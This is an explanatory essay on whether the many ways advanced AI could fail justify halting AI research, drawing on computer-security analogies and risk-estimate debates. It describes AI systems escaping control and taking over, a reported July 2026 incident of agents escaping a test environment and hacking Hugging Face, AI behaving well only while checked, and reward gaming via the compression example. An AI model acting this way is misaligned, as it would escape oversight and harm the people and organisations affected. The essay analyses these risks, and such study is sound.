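# Does Taking Many AI Failure Modes Seriously Mean Halting AI Research?

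## The argument from many failure modes to a halt

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it has many failure modes, or distinct ways of going wrong, that could be disastrous. Some of these carry existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the same people doubt that anyone could make AI safe by listing disaster scenarios and blocking each one, and some of them conclude that AI research must halt. Others reply that engineers seldom work from complete lists of disasters, and that safety comes from design principles (rules for building a system that limit harm whatever the cause of failure), tests, and the practices that a field expects of competent developers.

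The argument that danger is a reason to stop entered mainstream American politics in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading laboratories were gambling with everyone's lives. Days later, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Vice President JD Vance responded on the All-In Podcast: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The fuller quotation in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* shows that he was rebuking companies that build dangerous systems and then ask governments for regulation. He added that if such systems already existed, the companies should build defences and give them to the firms that need them. He did not ask for a moratorium, which is a halt agreed or imposed across many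 developers.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had drawn the inference more carefully in May 2023, just after he left Google. He told a conference that for anyone who takes the existential risk seriously, "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction* quotes that sentence but omits what came next. According to Brown's report on the same talk, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton thought that stopping might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries compete and because medicine stands to gain. Three years later, he advised different research rather than a halt. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he said that someone who cared about humanity's future might place "lots and lots of bets"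 on developing better beings, whereas someone chasing a trillion dollars would build one huge computer.

Coxon's case shows that the inference depends little on any particular disaster. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, citing The Guardian, reports that he admitted specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone are very difficult to convey. He still called for radical action to slow down work on AI.

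### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

1. Advanced AI has many failure modes, some of them existential.
2. Enumeration cannot secure safety against them.
3. No other available method secures safety well enough.
4. Work whose safety nobody has secured must not continue.
5. People can carry out a halt, and a halt would leave them safer.

Therefore, AI research should halt.

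Steps 1 and 2 do not entail the conclusion, as the example of steam boilers shows. A boiler can overheat because of a jammed damper, a faulty gauge, a careless operator or some cause that no engineer has thought of. Nobody infers from these many dangerous failure modes that people must stop making boilers. Engineers cannot make a boiler safe by listing every cause, so they fit a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised it.

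A relief valve does nothing for a boiler that cracks at normal pressure. It protects people only from failures, known or unknown, that first raise the pressure. Anyone defending step 3 has to argue that dangerous AI failures have no similar common sign that a safeguard could respond to, or that a capable enough system would get around the safeguard.

Proposals for design principles, tests and best practices therefore all challenge step 3. Someone who makes them can accept that AI might kill everyone and that no list of scenarios will ever be complete, but dispute that the residual risk is still too large. Residual risk is the risk that remains after every safety measure, including risk from failure modes nobody has identified. Step 3 depends on what counts as "well enough", and two people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about that.

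Step 4 is a judgement about what developers may do, and no experiment will settle it. It applies both when there is good evidence that the work is dangerous and when nobody has shown that it is safe. Many people who would stop work in the first case would hesitate in the second. Step 5 combines the claims that a halt is feasible and that it would help, and either could be false even if the other is true. For example, governments might stop the most careful companies and so leave the field to careless ones.

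### How developers make current systems

Much of the case for step 3 starts from how developers make modern AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and other programmers can read it. To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure and give them random starting values. They choose a measure of error, such as how badly the model predicts the next word in a text. Then they run an algorithm called gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The algorithm repeats this for months, over trillions of words. The result is a set of numbers that performs the task, but Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers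 and understand what behaviours they encode. In an interview quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, Hinton compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, and said that the algorithm's interaction with data produced the networks.

So when a model misbehaves, its developers usually have no faulty line to find and correct. They learn what it does mainly by watching it. It is unclear how much this supports a halt. Collier points out in *More Was Possible* that developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of human values and habits of thought, and that the misbehaviour seen so far has mostly had understandable causes. She adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he expected programmers to craft it by hand. He reached that conclusion before these systems existed,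 so it can hardly rest on how they are trained.

### The case that accepts every step

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept all five steps. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They do not say that any system that exists today will kill everyone.

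The case MIRI's researchers make for a halt differs from the bare argument in one respect, because they think many failure modes lead to the same outcome. They argue that training for success produces systems that pursue goals, and that these goals will be odd by-products of training, much as the human taste for ice cream is an odd by-product of selection for survival. For almost any goal, they argue, a capable system does better if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its goals. On this account, nobody needs to know which failure will come to predict the outcome, just as a chess amateur can predict that an engine will win without foreseeing its moves.

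On step 3, that other methods fall short, they reject the obvious candidates one at a time:

- **Tests.** Developers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Kraus reports the authors' comparison with a spacecraft bound for Mars that engineers have tested only on Earth.
- **Inspection.** Better tools for reading a network's internals would help people to see problems, which is different from fixing them. MIRI's researchers add that the machinery that makes a system dangerous is the same machinery that makes it useful, and that training a model out of suspicious thoughts may only hide them.
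- **Help from AI.** A system clever enough to work out alone how to align a superintelligence (to give it the goals its makers intend) would already be too dangerous to trust.

They expect extinction by default, and MIRI's research leadership puts its probability above 90 percent without aggressive intervention. Because anyone with that expectation would want to stop, they need almost no further argument for step 4 and no special rule about unproven safety.

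Step 5 is harder for them to defend. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that governments already ban or heavily regulate many technologies, and that waiting is not an option because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they respond to the worry that some country would cheat by arguing that a state which understood the threat would not want to die either. But they concede in the same piece that a government which saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Their defence of step 5 therefore depends on persuading rival governments to share something close to their own confidence in doom, because moderate worry would not be enough.

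### What the book claims, and what critics reject

Reviewers disagree about both what the thesis requires and whether it is true. Collier reads it as depending on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump in AI from below human ability to far above it. Without such a jump, she argues, people would get more than one attempt, and studying present systems would teach them something about later ones. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. A colleague at MIRI has defended him by comparing AI progress to the army of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but on some day a coup becomes possible, and testing the general before he could stage one is a poor guide to what he will do once he can. The comparison shows that there can be a threshold even when progress is gradual. It does not show how much of what developers learn below the threshold still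 applies above it, which is what step 3 depends on. MIRI claims that such work is insufficient, but critics often attack the stronger claim that it is worthless.

Kraus thinks the argument leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, and what people will do before one exists. He finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be both capable enough to contribute to alignment research and safe enough to use. He also suggests having cheap, fast models check the memories and outputs of stronger ones for signs of scheming. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience, but finds its thesis unpersuasive and its recommendations poor.

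Such critics accept step 1 and deny step 3, as do most people who work on AI safety. According to Collier, these researchers expect enough continuity between present and future systems to do useful work now at an acceptably low risk. Frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems, take the same side in practice by continuing to build them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a slower pace, common safety standards and outside monitors. By asking for more time, though, he concedes something to step 3, because he thinks the methods can be made good enough but may not be at the present speed.

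Step 4 also has a different kind of opponent. The economist Joshua Gans describes a paper in which Chad Jones, also an economist, accepts that superintelligent AI might kill everyone and that people can stop developing it. Jones then treats stopping as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. If AI brings large enough gains, some risk may be worth taking, and a lack of proven safety is not by itself a reason to stop.

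Many politicians deny step 5. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would lose the race with China, which he called a threat to every American. Hinton also denies step 5 in his remark about naivety, although he would have liked a halt to be possible. President Trump rejected the first step and called the warnings a hoax.

### Why a high risk does not settle the matter

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book critically in 2025. He called the risk of an AI takeover enormously important, but wrote that the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments implemented it badly, and drew attention away from more practical measures. A member of MIRI's staff took him to be telling governments to do nothing, which shows how easily opposition to a ban can be mistaken for opposition to any action. MacAskill replied that he wasn't saying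 that. He thought the risk was high, somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, and favoured taking every useful measure at once, including building the means to slow AI down later. He rejected the claim that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

MacAskill's critic had argued that his hopes rested on several disputed premises, which left at least a one in ten chance of ruin, and that anyone whose family was boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing would stop them. The comparison is forceful, but it assumes that staying on the ground is safe. Let *r* be the risk if work continues with the best available safety measures, and *h* the risk that would remain under a halt. A high *r* is not enough to justify a halt, because *h* must also be lower than *r* by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of halting. If *r* is 10 percent, a halt that everyone observes might bring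 the risk close to zero, while one that restrains only the most careful developers and lets others catch up might leave it at 10 percent or raise it. MacAskill and his critic disagreed about *h* and about how far ordinary measures can lower *r*, and much less about whether the situation was dangerous.

The confusion has had practical consequences. MacAskill described a conversation with someone who took AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the philanthropic money going to AI safety. The conversation was unproductive because the potential donor understood "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development" and thought that was foolish.

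### Three things a halt could stop

The conclusion speaks of "AI research", and people who use the phrase have different kinds of work in mind.

Hardly anyone asks for a halt to all AI research, which would stop everything from new learning algorithms to medical image analysis, and possibly safety research as well. Kraus describes Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting to suspend all efforts to make machines think, but the treaty language he quotes from them covers research and development "that could result in superintelligence". MIRI's staff treat self-driving cars and narrow medical tools separately.

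A halt to **frontier training** would stop developers from making systems more capable than today's best, but existing systems would stay in use. More than 27,000 people signed the 2023 open letter, which called for such a halt to last at least six months. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

A halt to **deployment** would let companies train and test new systems but not release them.

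These halts guard against different failure modes. Stopping deployment protects the public from a faulty product, but not from a system that causes harm during testing, as happened in July 2026 when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stopping frontier training would prevent stronger systems, but people could still do whatever the present ones allow, which is the situation Vance had in mind when he spoke of building defences. Researchers could also still find methods that need less computation. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban some research too, because enough breakthroughs could make it effectively impossible to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

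Which halt the argument supports depends on where step 3, the claim that no available method is good enough, is true. A hospital that uses a program to read X-rays can compare the program's readings with those of doctors, measure how often it errs, and switch it off. The program's failures may be serious, but ordinary methods can find and contain them. Step 3 is most plausible for frontier systems, whose abilities their makers cannot fully predict, and for the research that would put such systems within reach of many more people.

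## Why blocking a list of disaster scenarios does not secure safety

Step 2 of the argument is that blocking a list of disaster scenarios cannot secure safety. Most of its support comes from computer security, where defenders have spent decades listing attacks and blocking them one at a time, and attackers have kept getting in.

### Listing the bad and listing the good

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, called this habit "enumerating badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He thought it had made sense when defenders knew of only about 15 ways to break into a network and could think about each one and block it. By his account, harmful programs began to far outnumber legitimate ones around 1992. When he wrote, some industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer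 had about 30 legitimate programs.

Apart from its length, a list of bad programs is a problem because it allows anything it leaves out. A computer that works from such a list will run a new virus until somebody discovers it and adds it. A computer that runs only approved programs will refuse the virus even if nobody has ever seen it. Ranum called these policies "default permit" and "default deny". The defenders know equally little about the new virus in both cases, but their ignorance hurts them only under default permit.

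Ranum had tried the second policy on a bank's website. His client owned a device that could redirect requests by web address, and wanted to use it to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site instead, and to divert all other requests to a locked-down machine that served only images and error pages. A request that exploited an undiscovered flaw would then be diverted, just like a mistyped address, unless it matched an approved one.

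The same reversal helped him notice trouble. In 1994 he wrote software to alert administrators to unexpected events in a firewall's logs. The first version looked for known bad signs. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest. It turned up errors that he says he would never have thought to look for.

Ranum was just as scornful of "penetrate and patch", in which testers attack a finished product, programmers repair the flaw, and the testers attack again. He argued that if this worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security flaws, but people had found two or three a month for ten years. He contrasted Internet Explorer with the mail programs Postfix and qmail, whose designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions. People had found very few bugs in either program.

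This evidence comes mostly from one man's career, and a browser has to handle far more kinds of content than a mail program. A count of the flaws in Internet Explorer also doesn't measure how many break-ins the patches prevented. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a reply to Ranum, defended the practice as essential.

Default deny is also hard to apply, because somebody has to know what to approve. When Ranum described the idea to executives, they told him that nobody could know every program a large company relies on. He asked how they could call themselves technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. Miessler, in *markus ranum an idealist to a fault*, liked the idea but thought Ranum too idealistic. The executives' objection is stronger for general-purpose AI, because people use these systems to produce answers and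 programs that nobody has written before. No one can approve each of them in advance, although developers can still restrict the tools and accounts a system may use.

### How a search finds a rare failure

A defender of such lists might accept all this and reply that most unlisted failures are too rare to matter. Yudkowsky (2017) answered with a calculation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Amber asks why security needs its own methods when every programmer already tries to stop software from misbehaving.

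Coral imagines a system that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the system do something its designer never intended. That is a vast number of failures, but the chance that a random input is one of them is

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

Finding the first failure by testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Neither ordinary use nor any feasible number of random tests would expose the problem. But an attacker who understands how the system works does not choose inputs at random and might find a failure in an afternoon.

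Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer has to outwit a clever opponent. Coral says this is almost right, but the important point is that something is selecting for unusual outcomes, whether or not it is an enemy. A designer who lists failure modes will tend to include those that happen by accident and those that come easily to mind. A strong search can find behaviour the designer never imagined, so the designer can't rely on that behaviour being rare.

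### The password file

Coral's next example is the file where a computer keeps its users' passwords. A programmer who imagines a thief reading this file might hide it in a special area of the disk. That blocks one route, but the code that hides the file may contain bugs, or the thief may find a way to read the disk without going through that code.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and the thief can try to steal the key. Coral asks why Amber wouldn't then encrypt the key too, hide the second key elsewhere, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places.

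That would help little, as some invented numbers show. If a thief had a 10 percent chance of finding each key, and finding one made the others no easier to find, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But a thief who has found two has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and the same method will reveal the other five. If the chance of discovering such a method is 5 percent, the chance of losing all seven keys is at least 5 percent, and adding an eighth key will not bring it below that.

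Coral's own solution is a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to perform and impractical to reverse. When a user chooses a password, the computer hashes it and stores only the result. At each login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored one. A thief who copies the file gets only the hashed results, and typing one at the login prompt fails because the computer hashes it again.

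Hiding the password file and encrypting it each block a theft that somebody imagined. With either measure, the system is still safe only if nobody can get at the file and its key. Storing only hashes of the passwords removes that condition, so the designer doesn't need to list the ways a thief might read the file.

The hash does not make the system perfectly safe. A thief could hash a million common passwords and look for matches. Designers therefore add a random string, or salt, to each password before hashing it, which makes tables prepared in advance useless. They still restrict access to the file, in case the hash has a weakness. Coral approves of such extra defences as long as they back up one that should work by itself.

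Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and defending against them "ordinary paranoia". He thinks the rarer skill is to write down why one believes a system is safe and then remove as many of the assumptions as possible. He once discussed how to monitor an AI that was improving itself overnight, and the other person thought it unlikely to improve very fast. Yudkowsky answered that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, so that nobody would have to guess its speed.

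### One design against every attack

A comparison with bridges in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why a defender's task is so lopsided. Someone who wants a bridge has to find one design that stands up. Someone who wants a secure system has to find one design that withstands every attack an opponent could think of. Written more formally:

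- **Bridge:** there is a design *d* such that *d* stands.
- **Security:** there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *d* withstands *a*.

A design is secure only if it withstands every possible attack, so one successful attack is enough to show that it is insecure. Blocking a thousand attacks does not prove that it is secure, because they are only some of the possible attacks and the next one may succeed.

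Taken literally, the contrast is too sharp, since a bridge also has to stand in every wind and under every load. But wind does not change in response to the bridge's design, so an engineer can look up the strongest gusts of the past century, add a margin, and be fairly confident about the next gust. Past attacks are a poor guide to an attacker who has read about them and is looking for something else.

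The article includes a story about a builder who owns a machine that will perform a dangerous action only when it receives a 20-character password. To block the break-ins he has imagined, he puts the machine in a locked room that needs 12 keys, fits explosives that will destroy it if anyone comes through the walls, and gives it its own power supply. He also proves mathematically that the program can reply only "Yep" or "Nope".

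The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right character. An attacker can try every possible first character, measure the delays, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. A password of 20 lowercase letters has 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸, but this attacker needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out random network delays. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated attack of this kind on real web servers in 2003.

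The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies, not their timing. Standard practices would have helped him even though he had never heard of timing attacks. For example, if he had limited how often anyone could guess, the attacker could not have collected enough measurements.

Extra safeguards can also do harm. The Germans' Enigma cipher machine scrambled each letter through a series of wheels, and in 1926 its designers added another wheel that sent the letter back through the series. This scrambled the message further, but it also meant that no letter could ever stand for itself, which was extremely useful to the codebreakers.

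### Categories of failure

Even if nobody can list every failure, perhaps someone could list every *category* of failure and find one defence for each. There should be far fewer categories, and a single measure can deal with many thefts at once, as the password hash does.

elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, thinks that even this is probably impossible for advanced AI. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. The essay nevertheless urges developers to plan for as many failure modes as they can conceive, on the ground that a system will exhibit any failure mode that its designers did not build it to resist. elspood used to require software teams to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature. A customer might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, for instance, or try to pay minus 100 dollars and receive a refund.

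The essay's best example is cross-site scripting, a flaw in websites that display text typed by their users. If a user types program code and the site inserts it into a page unchanged, other people's browsers may run it. elspood tested one organisation's site every year and reported the same flaw each time. The organisation wrote filters to catch the particular code in the latest report but never fixed the cause. The filters grew more and more complicated, and elspood kept finding code that got past them. The proper fix is to convert everything a user types into a form that browsers can only display, which works regardless of what the user types.

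Even so, elspood recommends listing disaster scenarios, under the heading "Blacklists Are Useless, But Make Them Anyway". The software industry saw many examples of cross-site scripting before most people in it understood the general solution, and nobody can tell beforehand which example will lead to the insight. One commenter objected that a few people had known the correct fix from the beginning. Another replied that if knowledge spreads so slowly even among security specialists, ordinary AI engineers will keep doing unsafe things for a long time.

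After years of looking for general solutions that make mistakes impossible, elspood had found them for only about 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in web applications. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, disappeared from web applications once programmers stopped managing memory directly. elspood doubted that most AI researchers would accept similar limits on their own work. These researchers would also have fewer examples to learn from, since the first real failure of a sufficiently powerful system might kill everyone.

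Another heading in the essay reads *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. elspood was referring to the halting problem, a theorem in computer science which establishes that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Similar limits apply to checking whether programs are secure. A commenter pointed out that a checker could still approve programs that it can prove secure, reject those that it can prove insecure, and send the rest back for their developers to simplify. elspood agreed that developers might be able to design systems that a checker could verify in this way, provided that someone first defined formally what the systems were supposed to do, which nobody has done for AI alignment.

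### Whether AI has an adversary

All these lessons come from people who defend systems against intruders, and it is not obvious that AI developers face one. A commenter on the Arbital article complained that Yudkowsky often reasons like a security expert about settings where no intelligent adversary exists yet. The commenter thought it sensible to assume that a powerful optimiser will optimise very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence.

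Other critics add that a training algorithm does not try to outwit the people who use it. They argue that developers would face an adversary only after failing to align a system, and that until then they need the reliability of ordinary engineering, which is much easier to achieve than security against attack.

Yudkowsky's side answers that a list can fail even if the AI isn't hostile. Arbital describes a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an AI for compressing the data from its senses. He expected it to do science and make art, because both help to find patterns in the world. But a system could score far higher by setting up devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. The system would have found a better way to do what Schmidhuber had asked, and he could have put that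 way on a list only if he had thought of it himself.

Another reply in the comments uses the same comparison with evolution as MIRI's researchers. A system that acquired its own goals as a by-product of training might have reason to behave as its developers wanted while they were checking. The critics may be right that an adversary appears only once alignment has failed, but that does little to help a developer who cannot tell whether it has failed.

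These examples show that search without malice can defeat a list, but not that training real systems will produce such search. Schmidhuber's case concerns an idealised machine that finds the best of all possible strategies, which is very different from a language model that predicts text. Real systems become more like that machine when developers train them to complete long tasks by any route that works. OpenAI's agents were searching for ways past a barrier when they escaped from their test environment in July 2026, whatever their reasons. The security analogy therefore seems to apply more strongly the harder a system searches, so it is weak for a program that reads X-rays and strong for a superintelligence.

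The commenter on Arbital also argued that some proposals for controlling AI will almost certainly fail for mundane reasons, such as making systems 100 times as expensive, while others have flaws that worry only someone who thinks like a security specialist. Researchers who concentrate on the second kind of problem may never produce anything developers could use, so the commenter preferred to find workable ideas first and scrutinise them more harshly later. That order is reasonable if there will be time for the later scrutiny. The commenter found the case for a sudden leap in AI abilities implausible, but anyone who expects such a leap will want the harsh scrutiny now.

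### The incentive to find flaws

Some critics distrust the security culture that the analogy comes from. Security researchers earn money and reputation by finding flaws, so they have a reason to report ones that no attacker could use, and they gain little recognition for finding that a system is secure. People who hear only about the flaws may become more pessimistic than the full evidence warrants. Hackers have a blunt rule that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should show a working attack or go away. The pseudonymous writer lc recommended this rule to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). Ranum similarly complained that marketing hype surrounded the disclosure of vulnerabilities, and he thought his profession should stop making heroes of hackers.

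The rule works well when a critic claims that a specific system has a specific flaw, but much less well when a developer claims to be almost certain that a system has no serious flaw. The developer is then making the bold claim, and a critic can reasonably doubt it without naming a flaw. Nobody could survive a full demonstration of an existential failure mode. Researchers can still demonstrate parts of one, for example by showing that a system deceives its testers when doing so helps it achieve its goal, and it is fair to expect them to try.

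Developers also cannot easily tell in advance which flaws are unimportant. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* recounts how companies sent automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, which included bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, similarly treat every crash as a security flaw, because even a crash that does no damage by itself proves that they were wrong about how their code behaves.

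### What lists are good for

Lists do prevent accidents, especially repeated ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue had worked for a company that, after a major data breach, hired expensive consultants to go through its code but never took the basic step that would have prevented a repeat. At another company, attackers got in through a cross-site scripting flaw because an engineer had used the standard command for printing text instead of the safe one. Anyone could have found the mistake by searching the code for the standard one. The commenter concluded that software is insecure mainly because most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia, and that checklists and standard principles would help them a lot.

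Yudkowsky's character Coral concedes that shallow defences are often good ideas. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a summary of Ranum's essay, accepts lists of bad things as an aid to spot fixes, but not as the main defence. Both positions are consistent with step 2, which is only the claim that listing bad things is not enough.

One comment on elspood's essay suggests a better kind of list, which bans outcomes rather than methods. A list of ways to kill a person will always be incomplete, but a rule against causing death covers them all. A boiler's relief valve has the same advantage because it responds to high pressure whatever the cause. But the valve can measure pressure before the boiler bursts. A rule against causing death helps only if something can recognise a deadly plan in time to stop it, and such a plan may look harmless until late.

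### From failed lists to a halt

Ranum told his clients to design their systems differently, not to disconnect from the internet. He also praised executives who wait before adopting a new technology, including one who planned to delay a wireless network for two years and then hire somebody who had built one elsewhere. But that plan worked only because other companies went ahead and made the mistakes. In 2017 Yudkowsky likewise concluded that developers should design an AI that never searches for ways to do harm, so that nobody has to block what it finds.

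The Arbital article goes further, imagining someone who asks a security professional for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake. It gives the correct answer as "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." The article takes this as a reason never to rely on outwitting a superintelligence, and instead to build one that does not want to hurt people. A reader who doubts that anyone knows how to build one like that could take it as a reason not to build one at all.

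elspood came close to saying as much, writing that a sane world would work out the necessary formal methods *before* creating machine intelligence. In the comments on *Security Mindset*, one participant brought up halting in passing and treated it mainly as a lost cause. Trying to get the industry to halt even obviously dangerous projects, this person thought, was part of what had left Yudkowsky burned out and pessimistic.

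elspood's view that the methods should come first does not follow from the failure of lists alone, since web developers have no complete list either and nobody asks them to stop. It depends on what happens after a failure. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, and its share price soon recovered. A company in that position can add the latest attack to its list and carry on, so an incomplete list may serve it tolerably well for decades. elspood expects no such second chance with a misaligned superintelligence.

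## How many failure modes add up to a probability of catastrophe

The total risk of catastrophe from an AI system depends on how likely each failure is, whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and whether the failures tend to happen together. A system with a hundred failure modes could therefore be much safer than a system with only one.

### When one failure is enough

Suppose a system has twenty failure modes, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance of avoiding all twenty catastrophes is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 18 percent.

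Now suppose that the same twenty failures nearly always come from one cause, such as a hidden goal that the system picked up in training. There is a 1 percent chance that the system has this goal. Without it, each failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening independently. The total risk is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.9999²⁰), or about 1.2 percent. This is about one-fifteenth of the earlier total, even though the list is just as long and each failure is about as likely as before.

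Repairs also have different effects in the two cases. If the failures are independent, blocking one lowers the total risk from 18.2 to 17.4 percent, and blocking ten still leaves 9.6 percent. If they share a cause, blocking nineteen may achieve almost nothing, because a system with the hidden goal can use the twentieth route, whereas removing the cause eliminates nearly all the risk. A halt is attractive because it would also prevent every failure at once, but a good design principle is attractive for a similar reason.

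An argument is called disjunctive if any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, made one because he thought people paid too much attention to a single story, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The story has many details, and a critic can reasonably doubt any of them. But an AI might not need to escape, because its owners could release it to keep up with competitors. They might also keep it officially confined but follow all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. The AI also wouldn't have to be better than people at everything if it was good enough at biological warfare or manipulating people.

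Refuting the escape story therefore doesn't refute the others. But the number of stories depends partly on how they are divided. Sotala lists two levels of advantage that an AI might have over humanity, three broad ways for it to gain autonomy, and the choice between one AI and several, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Splitting "escape" into escape by persuasion and escape through a technical weakness raises the count to 16 without making the world more dangerous.

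Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also argues that there are many separate ways to fail. He thinks that governments, alignment researchers and the companies building AI all have to get many things right for humanity to survive, and that failure in any of these areas could be fatal. He accepts that these requirements are correlated, since people who are much more competent than he expects at one task will probably be better at the others too. He therefore acknowledges that listing more requirements can't push his estimate of humanity's chances below the probability that he is wrong about its competence.

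### When several things must go wrong together

In a conjunctive argument, a catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold, while in a disjunctive argument any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a conjunctive catastrophe can be no more likely than its least likely condition, and a disjunctive one must be at least as likely as its most likely condition.

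The best-known conjunctive argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asked how likely it was that, by 2070:

1. people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works;
2. they will have strong incentives to do so;
3. it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use;
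4. some of these systems will seek power and cause enormous damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total;
5. this will end with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered; and
6. that outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the results. In April 2021 he got about 5 percent. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

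Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that this method tends to produce low numbers. People are reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises lowers the product. Three premises at 50 percent give 12.5 percent, and six give about 1.6 percent. People can also forget to update on the earlier stages. If the first two stages of a prediction come true, whoever made it probably understood something, so the later stages deserve more confidence than they did at the start. Soares calls these errors the multi-stage fallacy. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Carlsmith's figure for the same version was about 5 percent.

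Carlsmith's replies, printed alongside the comments, defend the method. He thought that "AI will arrive by 2070" and "we will fail to control it and all die" were plainly separate claims, and that reasonable people could doubt them for separate reasons. He added that some events really are conjunctive, like winning the lottery while being struck by lightning. Soares suggested a fairer test: write out the conditions for survival as well, and compare the two lists. When Soares offered three such conditions, Carlsmith answered that humanity surely had some chance even if not all three were met. For example, alignment might be easy enough for a mediocre group of researchers to manage.

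Lifland similarly complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how people might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how they would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that this biases estimates of the risk downwards.

Listing the conditions for both catastrophe and survival is a useful check because the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe and gets 5 percent, then does the same for survival and also gets 5 percent, has made a mistake. The mistake is usually including a condition that the outcome doesn't strictly require.

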